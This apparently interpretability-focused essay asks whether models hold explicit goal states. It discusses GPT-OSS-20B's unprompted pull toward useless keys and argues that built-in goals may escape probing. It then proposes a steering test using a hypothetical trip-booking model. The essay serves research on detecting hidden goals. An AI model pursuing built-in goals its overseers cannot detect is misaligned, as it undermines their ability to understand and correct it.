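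GPT-OSS-20B may have had a tacit end of this kind. Some of Arghal and colleagues' grids had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short, the model took the one with the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Such an association could make the model move towards keys without any state that represents collecting them.

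### Looking for a goal direction

If goals can be tacit, failing to find a goal direction doesn't show that a model lacks the goal. Researchers who catalogued every feature in a model and found none for gaining power could not conclude that it would never seek power.

A goal that never changes is especially hard to find by probing, because a probe needs examples with the goal and examples without it. If a model pursued the same goal in every text, every example would have the same label, so no activation could carry any information about the label. Researchers would have to compare the model with a version that lacked the goal, such as a copy saved earlier in training.

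A defender of the search can reply that flexible planning needs explicit goal states. Suppose a model can pursue any of 20 goals and get around any of 30 obstacles. If it had a separate habit for each combination, it would need 600. A far simpler design would have one state that indicates the current goal and a general procedure that reads that state and looks for ways to achieve the goal. A model that can take on new goals and overcome new obstacles probably works something like this.

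This is a good argument about goals that a model takes from its instructions, because these vary and something has to record which one applies. But that record might be the instruction itself, which the model can reread, rather than a single direction. The argument is weaker for goals built in by training. A heater that always keeps a room at 21°C doesn't need a dial, and the Sokoban agent plans flexibly although its goal never changes. Unfortunately, built-in goals are the ones alignment researchers most need to find, since they don't appear in any instruction.

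### Blocking the usual route

If a candidate state sets a model's goal, changing that state should change which outcome the model looks for ways to achieve. The best way to check is to change the state and then block the way the model would normally use.

Suppose a model books trips, and a traveller in Paris asks to reach Lyon as fast as possible. A researcher has found an internal state that may represent the goal of keeping costs down, and raises it to its usual level when someone asks for a cheap trip. The model usually saves money by buying an advance ticket, so the researcher makes the page for advance tickets fail. The express costs €90 and a "Super Saver" ticket costs €45. Separate tickets from Paris to Dijon and from Dijon to Lyon cost €19 and €14, or €33 in total, but the model will find this price only if it looks up both fares.

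| What the model does | What the edit probably changed |
|---|---|
| Praises low prices but books the express | Only its wording |
| Retries the advance-ticket page, then books the express | A habit of using that page |
| Books the "Super Saver" without checking other fares | A preference for things described as bargains |
| Compares routes and books the two tickets for €33 | The end for which it seeks means |

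The model must also be able to find the €33 tickets when asked for the cheapest trip. Otherwise, its failure after the edit would only show a lack of skill. The researcher should repeat the test with different obstacles and with a rival vector, such as one for caution. The Sokoban experiment covered half of this test, because the edit blocked the agent's usual route and the agent found another, but its goal stayed the same.

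Even if the model books the €33 tickets, the edit may have changed its belief about what the traveller wanted rather than its own goal. To check, the researcher can ask the model what the traveller wanted. If it answers "the cheapest trip", the edit probably changed that belief, and the model booked the cheapest trip because it still had the goal of being helpful. If it answers "the fastest trip" but has booked the cheapest, the edit is more likely to have changed its goal.

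If a model reasons in writing, the edit might only make it write "I should find the cheapest fare" and then follow that sentence. The researcher can check this by inserting the same sentence into the reasoning of an unedited model. If that model also finds the €33 tickets, the sentence is enough to explain the search.

The test combines two kinds of evidence that some philosophers think a claim about goals requires. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both internal representations and dispositions to act when they study beliefs, desires and intentions. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that matching internal states to such categories is too fragile without support from behaviour. In this test, whether we should call the state a goal depends on what the model does when its first plan fails.

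Behaviour can also help identify the goal more exactly. Ward formally defines an agent's intention in terms of the reasons for its choices, and uses the definition to infer intentions from behaviour. One way to test a reason is to remove it. If the traveller's employer will refund any fare, a model that aims to find the lowest price still has a reason to keep comparing tickets, but a model that aims to save the traveller money does not.
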